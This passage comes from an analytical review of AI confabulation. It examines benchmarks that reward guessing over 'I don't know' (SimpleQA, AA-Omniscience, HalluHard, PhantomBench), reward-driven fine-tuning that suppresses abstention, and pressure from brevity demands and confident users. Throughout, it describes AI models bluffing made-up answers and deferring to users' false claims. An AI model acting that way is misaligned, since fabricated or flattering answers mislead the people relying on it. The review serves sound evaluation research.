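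Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, come closer to varying both the premise and familiarity. Six models wrongly treated invented terms and names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Jung and Gonen also tested rare and common real concepts, but the premise that an item exists is false only for the invented ones, so no familiar item is paired with a false premise. Researchers could separate the two factors by asking when a famous physicist and an obscure one each won a prize that neither received.

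## How scoring, training and prompts push models to answer

A model may make up an answer to a clear question because past scoring and training favored answering. Developers compare models on tests that give no credit for declining, and often train them with rewards that work the same way. Users also push models to answer when they ask for a short reply or sound sure of themselves. These influences mostly raise a, the chance that a model answers a question whose answer it lacks, without changing what the training data contains.

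### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right is therefore worth p points on average, while declining is worth zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof is trivial, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

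"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks score answers such as "I don't know". Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with made-up content. Several of the other nine also use a language model as the grader, and it may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

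The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the kind of question. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that guesses at 40 questions it can't answer gains 10 points on average. If the 40 questions ask for birthdays, it gains about a tenth of a point.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, show how little guessing can buy on open questions. Kalai and colleagues compare the company's older o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5:

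| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini above the other model, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

o4-mini answered almost every question, which gained it two points if the two models know about equally much. On open questions, a large lead in accuracy has to come mostly from knowledge. These numbers therefore don't support the conclusion that the blog Live in the Future draws from Kalai and colleagues' work, that the top-scoring models are the ones most willing to bluff rather than the ones that know the most. Still, a small incentive to guess can have a large effect on behavior if developers keep selecting for accuracy and nothing counteracts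 it.

OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence which models developers build and release, and this influence is hard to measure. Nobody has changed the scoring on a major leaderboard and compared the resulting models with those developers would otherwise have built. Experiments on training rewards provide more direct evidence, because researchers can add or remove the incentive.

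### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question come with a stated confidence threshold, t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

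A guess with probability p of being right has a positive average score exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
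|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is the right penalty for a threshold of two thirds.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use or have used them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that developers should build it into the benchmarks they already use. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more readily wins when the penalty for errors is small, and a more cautious one wins when it is large, so developers will disagree about which is better. If the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Auditors can also compare its accuracy and error rate at different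 thresholds to check whether it adjusts.

Gemini 3 Pro's SimpleQA results show why it matters whether a model is told the penalty for wrong answers. It got 71% right and 28% wrong, so with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer it would score −13 per 100 questions, while a program that declined every question would score 0. But nobody had told it that errors would be penalized so heavily, and it might have declined more questions if they had.

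People who ask a chatbot about a drug or a court case don't state a threshold, so under this proposal developers would still have to choose one for ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to do, but that this harm varies too much between uses and users for such a penalty to be practical.

The other problem is specific to unfamiliar questions. A model can only compare its confidence with t, and distribution shift can make that confidence wrong. For example, the model that learned to infer birthplaces from surnames is 90% confident in its guess, so it answers when t = 0.75. That is the right choice for people like those in its training data. But for a group in which surname and birthplace are unrelated, it is wrong 99.5% of the time and scores about −2.98 per question. The penalty exposes this failure on a test that includes such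 people, but it gives the model no way to detect it.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a large factual test that does penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. Another asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

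These questions are niche, so they are close to the kind on which models confabulate most. Fewer than 2% of them first became answerable in 2025, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle new topics.

The models have no search tool. Their instructions ask for just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues combine the counts into two measures:

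index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, although the instructions don't state the penalty. The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

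Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had an index above zero. The table compares four of those 36 with a leading model from the September 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. For each model, two of the figures come from these sources and the other two are calculated from the formulas, so the calculated figures could be off by a few points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
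|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but scored better on the index because it declined to answer far more often. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates, so increasing a model's size evidently doesn't by itself make it better at declining when it lacks the answer.

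In the last row, Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it had far more knowledge. Surprisingly, when it didn't get a question right, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer. In the formula for wrong answers, u appears to have fallen while a rose. The rise in a may be partly due to the questions, since those that a stronger model still misses may be ones on which it has misleading partial knowledge. Most of the improvement in the index over that year still seems to have come from greater knowledge.

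GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in September 2026, at 44. It ranked below the top three entries for accuracy, the third of which scored 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly.

#### How a tiny model gets a rate of 1%

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate in those standings, at 1%. The next lowest rates are 12% and 13%. Such a small model can't store many of these facts, so it must decline almost every question. Suppose it answers 3 questions in 100 correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 96. Its hallucination rate is then 1/97, or about 1%, and its index is 2.

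A model with the 4.2% reported for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would have come second, so the September standings don't confirm that figure.

Declining almost everything can be the right policy for a model that knows almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can easily say it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. But a very low rate on a difficult test isn't enough to tell whether a model recognizes its limits or has learned to decline everything. Kang and colleagues' control copy learned to decline at random, a reminder that training can produce the second kind of model. Testing accuracy on easier questions would help tell the two apart.

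The index has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a program that always declined would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest halving the penalty in a future version. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declines would still score 0.

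#### One test among ten

Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this objection. Its overall Intelligence Index didn't include AA-Omniscience in late 2025, but Artificial Analysis lists it as one of the ten tests in version 4.2, from 2026.

A simple calculation shows how far that might go. Suppose that a leaderboard averages ten tests with equal weight, nine of which score accuracy, while the tenth also takes off a point for each wrong answer. If a model stops making guesses that have a probability p of being right, it loses p points per question on each of the nine. On the tenth it gains 1 − 2p, because such a guess was worth p − (1 − p). The average changes by

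(1 − 2p − 9p)/10 = (1 − 11p)/10

This is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. So the model gains by dropping guesses that are less likely than that to be right, and by still making the rest. The cutoff for the real Intelligence Index would be different, because it includes long practical tasks as well as short questions. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way on every test. A model could instead learn to decline only when the instructions invite it to, as they do in AA-Omniscience, and keep guessing everywhere else.

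### Rewards for correct answers during training

Training rewards change a model directly, whereas benchmarks affect it only through its developers' choices. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which developers use to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of response that were rewarded more likely. If every training problem has an answer, "I don't know" never receives a reward, just as it never scores on a benchmark that measures accuracy.

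Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable word problems before and after reinforcement finetuning. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

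In one example, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues had removed the information about where the numbers start. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, had made these through changes such as deleting a condition, making it vague or contradicting it. On these problems, the model being trained earned the reward only for answering "I don't know." The table shows results after training without and with this replacement.

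| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Grade-school problems solved | 2023 competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

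Because the experiment changes only the training reward, it is good evidence that rewarding correct answers makes models decline less often and that a different reward can reverse this. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems than the others. It declined about 90% of unanswerable questions only when that share was 30%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama's average on the answerable tests fell from about 36% to 25%.

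Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, because the effect carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The evidence for this is weaker, because the factual questions were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, while every answerable test was in mathematics. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on those questions and lost nothing on the other tests. Ordinary trivia questions would have shown whether the models were doing this.

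The reward also trains the wrong behavior for niche questions. A model gets no reward for declining a problem that has an answer, even one far beyond its ability, and none for a wrong answer. So the best policy is to decline when the question looks unanswerable and to guess when it is merely too hard. A question about STARD10 has an answer, so a model that had learned this policy perfectly would guess. Kang and colleagues' experiment with trivia-style exam questions is more relevant here, because it deducted points for wrong answers and let the model decline without penalty.

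Two of the researchers hand-checked a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had modified and found that about 13% failed to meet their criteria. The training may therefore have rewarded some models for declining problems they could have solved.

### Do reasoning models confabulate more?

Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini for the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Their own experiment also suggests this, as does some of the evidence from AbstentionBench, where two models with reasoning training abstained far less than the assistants they were built from.

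OpenAI's later models are evidence against a general rule. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before answering and are about equally accurate, yet one declined 1% of the questions and the other declined 52%. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its earlier models, especially when reasoning. The French testing company Giskard reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that more capable models do better on its misinformation tests, although it warns in the title that reasoning models don't guarantee better security.

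More reasoning effort makes little difference to the leading models' results on AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh", and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of questions correctly at "xhigh" and 67% at its maximum setting.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "reasoning" to mean two things. One is writing out intermediate steps before answering, which Calderon and colleagues found helps models recall facts they have stored. This should turn some wrong answers into right ones. The other is the training that produces reasoning models, which often rewards correct final answers and can teach a model never to decline to answer. Which effect is stronger in a given model may depend on what its developers rewarded, and that may be why o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini behave so differently.

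### Demands for brevity and confident users

The user's request, or the hidden instructions a company adds to it, can also push a model toward answering. Companies often ask for short replies because they are faster and cheaper to produce. To test the effect, Giskard gave models the same questions with neutral instructions and with instructions to be concise, as part of *Phare* (2025), a multilingual benchmark it developed with Google DeepMind and the European Union.

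Most of the models became less reliable when told to be brief. Giskard, as DIGIT quotes it, puts the worst drop in resistance to hallucination at 20%. A summary on the news aggregator Ground News gives figures for two models:

| Model | Neutral instructions | Concise answer requested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% |

If these secondhand figures are right, the 20% drop is in percentage points, Gemini's failure rate more than doubled from 16% to 36%, and GPT-4o's rose from 26% to 37%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

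It isn't obvious why asking for brevity should have this effect, because "I don't know" is as short as any answer. According to Ground News, the researchers explained that a demand for brevity forces a model to choose between a short, inaccurate reply and declining. That choice is hardest when a question contains a false premise, because accepting the premise can take three words, while explaining what is wrong with it takes a sentence or two. Brevity may also stop a model from writing out steps that would help it recall the fact. If so, it would cause errors even on questions whose answers the model has stored, and so raise e as well as a.

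*Phare* also varied how sure the user sounded when asking the models, in effect, to confirm or correct dubious claims. An unsure user might begin with "I heard somewhere that", a confident one with "I just read that", and a very confident one with "I firmly believe that". Some of the very confident prompts cited an authority, such as an extremely smart teacher or friends at prestigious universities.

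The Decoder reports that many models were more likely to give false information when the user sounded very confident. Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama resisted the effect. Giskard suggests the effect could be a byproduct of training on human ratings, which encourages models to agree with users. Anthropic and Meta also use human feedback, so such training doesn't inevitably produce the effect.

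A user who confidently states a false claim causes a different kind of error from one who demands an obscure date. If the claim is a well-known myth, the model probably has the fact that refutes it but fails to use it, which raises e. If the claim is unfamiliar, the model has no contrary fact to use, so the user's confidence could have a larger effect. A natural test would be a prompt in which a lawyer confidently refers to a ruling that doesn't exist.

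Prompts can also encourage models to admit they don't know, but they don't always work, as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday showed. In AA-Omniscience, every model is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Of the questions Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get right, it still gave wrong answers to roughly three quarters rather than admitting it didn't know. Under the same instructions, models must also answer without explanation. *Phare*'s results suggest that this requirement could itself raise the error rate. Artificial Analysis could check by rerunning the test without it.

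## Experiments that separate the causes and combine them

In ordinary use, several causes of confabulation often act at once. A lawyer may ask about an obscure ruling, get one detail wrong and request a one-sentence answer. If the model then makes up a holding, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the fact, accepted the false premise or had no room to object. To find out, researchers have to change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

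One way to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity is to keep a question's wording the same and change its subject. For example, a researcher can ask "What are the dimensions of this painting?" about a painting in the Louvre and about one in a small local gallery. If a model makes more errors on the second, the wording can't be the reason. But unfamiliarity may not be the only reason, because the answer for an obscure subject may also be harder to guess, and a grader has fewer sources to check it against.

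Another way is to ask about an invented subject, as in the test on nonexistent microbes. This makes grading easy, but the question also has a false premise, which adds a second cause to the one being isolated. A model may also decline to answer only because the name looks made up.

Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the training data themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with their fictional people, but so far they have done this only with small models.

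### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on subjects where obscure facts are common and errors can have serious consequences. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an existing collection that includes bar exam problems. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines of similar age, so the unfamiliar material in this test is rare rather than new.

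Each conversation has three turns. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the exchange and writes a follow-up question. In law, research and medicine, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

An automatic judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, then checks the answers in four steps:

1. It extracts individual claims that come with a citation.
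2. It searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds, and downloads the full text of promising pages and PDFs.
3. It keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether that source fully supports the claim.

Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

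A claim fails if it is only partly supported, or if it is true but attached to the wrong paper. The resulting rate is a share of cited claims, so it isn't comparable with rates calculated per question. Programming is measured differently again, with the judge failing a whole response if it installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist.

To check the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labeling some 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge's labels matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the contents. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. SAFE, an older judge that uses only search snippets, matched the consensus on 81.8% of the contents. With so few claims, the 87.9% figure could easily be off by six points in either direction.

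The table gives hallucination rates, rounded to whole percentages, for ten of the 17 configurations tested. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
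| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 70% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 80% |

Without search, even GPT-5.2 failed on about three quarters of its cited claims in research and medicine. Some of those claims may still have been true, since it had to match each one to a source from memory. Search helped both models a lot in these two subjects, but it helped only Claude in law and only GPT-5.2 in programming.

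For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two checks separately. Search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting these figures from the unrounded overall rates gives the share of claims that cite a real paper for something it doesn't support. With search, that share fell from 45% to 23% for Claude but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. One likely reason these errors persist is that the models often can't open the PDFs that a search finds.

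#### What the main test cannot separate

Error rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first turn came back later. But the follow-up questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, a model wrote these questions under instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, which the opening bar exam problems don't require. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same follow-up question in a new conversation.

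Telling a model to cite something for every claim probably pushes it to answer, but this effect can't be isolated either, because every question in the three subjects includes that instruction. The research results also combine famous and obscure papers.

The programming questions come closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. With reasoning off, GPT-5 failed in 28.7% of its Python responses, 47.3% in R, 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Nearly all the models did best in Python, which is probably the language with the most code on the web. The gap is much smaller for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 20.0% of its Python responses and 23.3% of its Elixir ones.

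### Niche items against fabricated ones

Fan and colleagues ran a second test to find out whether models invent things freely or struggle specifically with obscure facts. The test has 350 short questions on art, research papers, geography, history and science. The questions on art and research papers use the same templates for niche and fabricated items. The niche items were works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, but both the work and the artist's connection to any gallery are made up.

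In both subjects, the models gave more false answers about the niche items and declined more often on the fabricated ones.

This result is surprising because niche questions should produce fewer errors than questions about fabricated items. A model may know the answer to a niche question or guess it correctly, but any answer about a fabricated item is wrong. By the earlier formula, the error rate is a on fabricated items and u·a·w + (1 − u)·e on niche ones. If a is the same for both, the niche rate can be higher only if e is greater than a, meaning that the model misstates facts it has learned at a higher rate than it describes things that don't exist. That is possible for a very cautious model, but the simpler explanation is that the models were more likely to answer when the item was real, which fits their higher abstention rate on fabricated items.

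Fan and colleagues suggest that a niche item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worth trying, while a fabricated one leaves none. The idea that traces matter agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that recognizing a name can suppress a refusal. The claim that a guess is worth trying is less convincing for some of the questions, such as one that asks for a paper's DOI (the code that identifies it online), because a guessed DOI is almost never right.

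The names may also explain part of the gap. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds more like a fantasy novel than something in a small gallery, so a model could decline to answer because of the style alone. To rule this out, researchers would need invented titles that people can't tell from real ones.

### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen reduced this problem by assembling their invented concepts from parts of real ones. To invent a term, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words or blends. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", with "entermolecule" a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent a named entity, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every result that appeared in Dolma, an open text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

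This left 62,411 concepts, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. (The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but its table adds up to 25,510, which also fits the total.) Almost half of the concepts are medical.

The basic questions ask whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each response abstains, and every response that doesn't counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate therefore measures a directly.

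Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. Their rates averaged 16.2% on existence and 33.4% on meaning, as noted earlier, but the models differed widely. Over all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, at 7.3%, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1%. Mistral 7B reached 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. None of the models could have learned anything about these concepts, so this tenfold range reflects only how readily each one answers.

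The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers for four models on 1,200 invented entities. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models in all, most of them on smaller subsets.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

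GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely accepted that an invented entity existed, but it gave a location 80% of the time when asked where the entity was. The names were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the wording must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a model able to reject a false claim may still accept it when a question presupposes it. The effect is not universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates hardly depend on the question.

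Extra training in a subject had mixed effects. On medical terms, the confabulation rate fell from 90% for Gemma 3 4B to 47% for MedGemma 4B, its medical version. But the rate rose from 67% to 76% with a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, and from 64% to 90% on legal terms with a legal version. The legal training may have made the pieces of the invented terms more familiar, or its examples may have contained few refusals, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

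The rates have errors in both directions. Absence from Dolma doesn't prove that a concept is meaningless. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug has hardly confabulated. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstaining responses and found false information about related concepts in 11.

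### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can replace rare ones in tests, which would be convenient because researchers can produce them in any quantity and need no expert to grade the answers. In tests covering 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, a model's abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with its rate on rare concepts, and only 0.322 with its rate on common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. When they abstained on common ones, they were more likely to accept that the concept existed and object that the question didn't apply to it.

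This seems to conflict with the finding by Fan and colleagues that models treat niche and fabricated items very differently, but much of the conflict disappears because the studies measured different things. A correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together, even if they are far apart. Suppose three models decline 90%, 80% and 70% of questions about invented concepts, and 50%, 40% and 30% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is 1, yet each model answers far more questions about the rare concepts. Jung and Gonen also compared how often models abstained on real concepts, which doesn't establish how often their answers were wrong.

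The items also differ. A rare concept in PhantomBench appears at most 15 times in Dolma, while a paper with 40 citations has its title in 40 reference lists and probably on many web pages. HalluHard's niche items may therefore be considerably more familiar to models than PhantomBench's rare concepts, which would be closer to invented ones.

The choice of models could also reverse the result. Let f be how familiar a subject is, from 0 for an invented one to 1 for a famous one. Suppose that the share of missing answers falls steadily with familiarity, so u = 1 − f, and that the readiness to answer rises from a₀ for an unknown name to 1 for a famous one. If every guess is wrong and the model never misstates a fact it has, then

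share answered wrongly = (1 − f) · (a₀ + (1 − a₀)f)

These straight lines are an invention for the sake of illustration. They give the following error rates for a cautious model and an incautious one:

| Familiarity f | Cautious model (a₀ = 0.1) | Incautious model (a₀ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (invented) | 10% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 (famous) | 0% | 0% |

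The cautious model does worst on partly familiar subjects, as in HalluHard, while the incautious model does worst on invented ones, because it answers nearly everything and has at least some of the facts about real subjects. In this formula, the harder category changes at a₀ = 0.5. On PhantomBench, Gemma 3 12B is above that value and Llama 3.1 8B is far below it, so the order of difficulty could be reversed between the two models.

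The two studies can therefore disagree without either being wrong. PhantomBench is a good way to rank models by how cautious they are with names they don't recognize, but it probably underestimates how often a cautious model will be wrong about a real but obscure protein or court case. Running the same models on both sets of items, with the same templates and separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers, would show how large the difference is.

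### When two causes act together

The formula for wrong answers predicts that some causes should do more damage together than the sum of what they do separately. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which w is 0.9 and e is 0:

| | Normal readiness to answer (a = 0.5) | Pressure to answer (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject (u = 0.1) | 4.5% wrong | 8.1% wrong |
| Unfamiliar subject (u = 0.6) | 27.0% wrong | 48.6% wrong |

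Unfamiliarity alone adds 22.5 percentage points and pressure alone adds 3.6. If the two simply added up, the error rate with both would be 30.6%. It is 48.6%, because pressure matters only for questions whose answer the model lacks, and there are now six times as many of those. The surplus is

w × (rise in u) × (rise in a) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

or 18 percentage points. Statisticians call such a surplus an interaction. It depends on the scale, because in ratios there is no surplus at all. Unfamiliarity multiplies the errors by 6, pressure multiplies them by 1.8, and both together multiply them by exactly 6 × 1.8 = 10.8.

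The example also assumes that an unfamiliar subject leaves *a* unchanged, which may be false and can only be settled by experiment. If the model can detect that a subject is unfamiliar, the pressure might affect it less. Lowering *a* from 0.9 to 0.6 in the last cell would reduce the error rate to 32.4% and remove almost all of the surplus.

#### Demands for confidence on unanswerable questions

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined a missing answer with pressure to give one. The study put 50 questions to three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. There were ten questions of each of five kinds:

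- answerable from the text in the prompt
- unanswerable, because the text was missing or didn't contain the answer
- accompanied by two sources that contradict each other
- accompanied by a text on the right topic that lacks the answer
- unanswerable, with an instruction demanding a confident answer

With no instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered five of the ten questions that came with a demand for confidence. The published totals imply that it answered one of the ten plain unanswerable questions. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time even if the demand had no effect.

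A larger version of this comparison still couldn't reveal an interaction, because the study doesn't include answerable questions with a demand for confidence. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten ordinary answerable questions correctly. If it did equally well with the demand added, the demand would affect only unanswerable questions, as the formula predicts. If the demand also led the model to make mistakes in using the text it was given, the effect would be more general.

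The main aim of the study was to compare two remedies. One is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The other is a gate, a separate program that blocks an answer when

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

is above 0.55. A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is how much the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The table gives the share of all 50 questions that each model answered when it should have abstained or, in the case of one GPT-3.5-turbo answer, got wrong.

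| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no errors, though they declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen's conclusion that getting close to zero errors required both the instruction and the gate therefore doesn't hold for these two models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate removed one of three errors. The gate performed badly when two sources conflicted. The GPT-4o models kept answering from the same source, so their answers looked consistent and well supported, and the gate let through seven out of ten.

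The gate scored better in a further test of 100 general questions with no accompanying text, but the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. The gate blocked all 100 answers, while GPT-3.5-turbo, when told to abstain without evidence, abstained on only 62. Without a text, C is zero, so an answer gets through only if A + P is at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The gate may therefore have blocked answers more because the text was missing than because the model couldn't answer correctly. If so, it would be a poor way to screen answers to niche questions typed into a chatbot, which usually come without a text whether or not the model can answer them correctly.

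#### Other partial evidence

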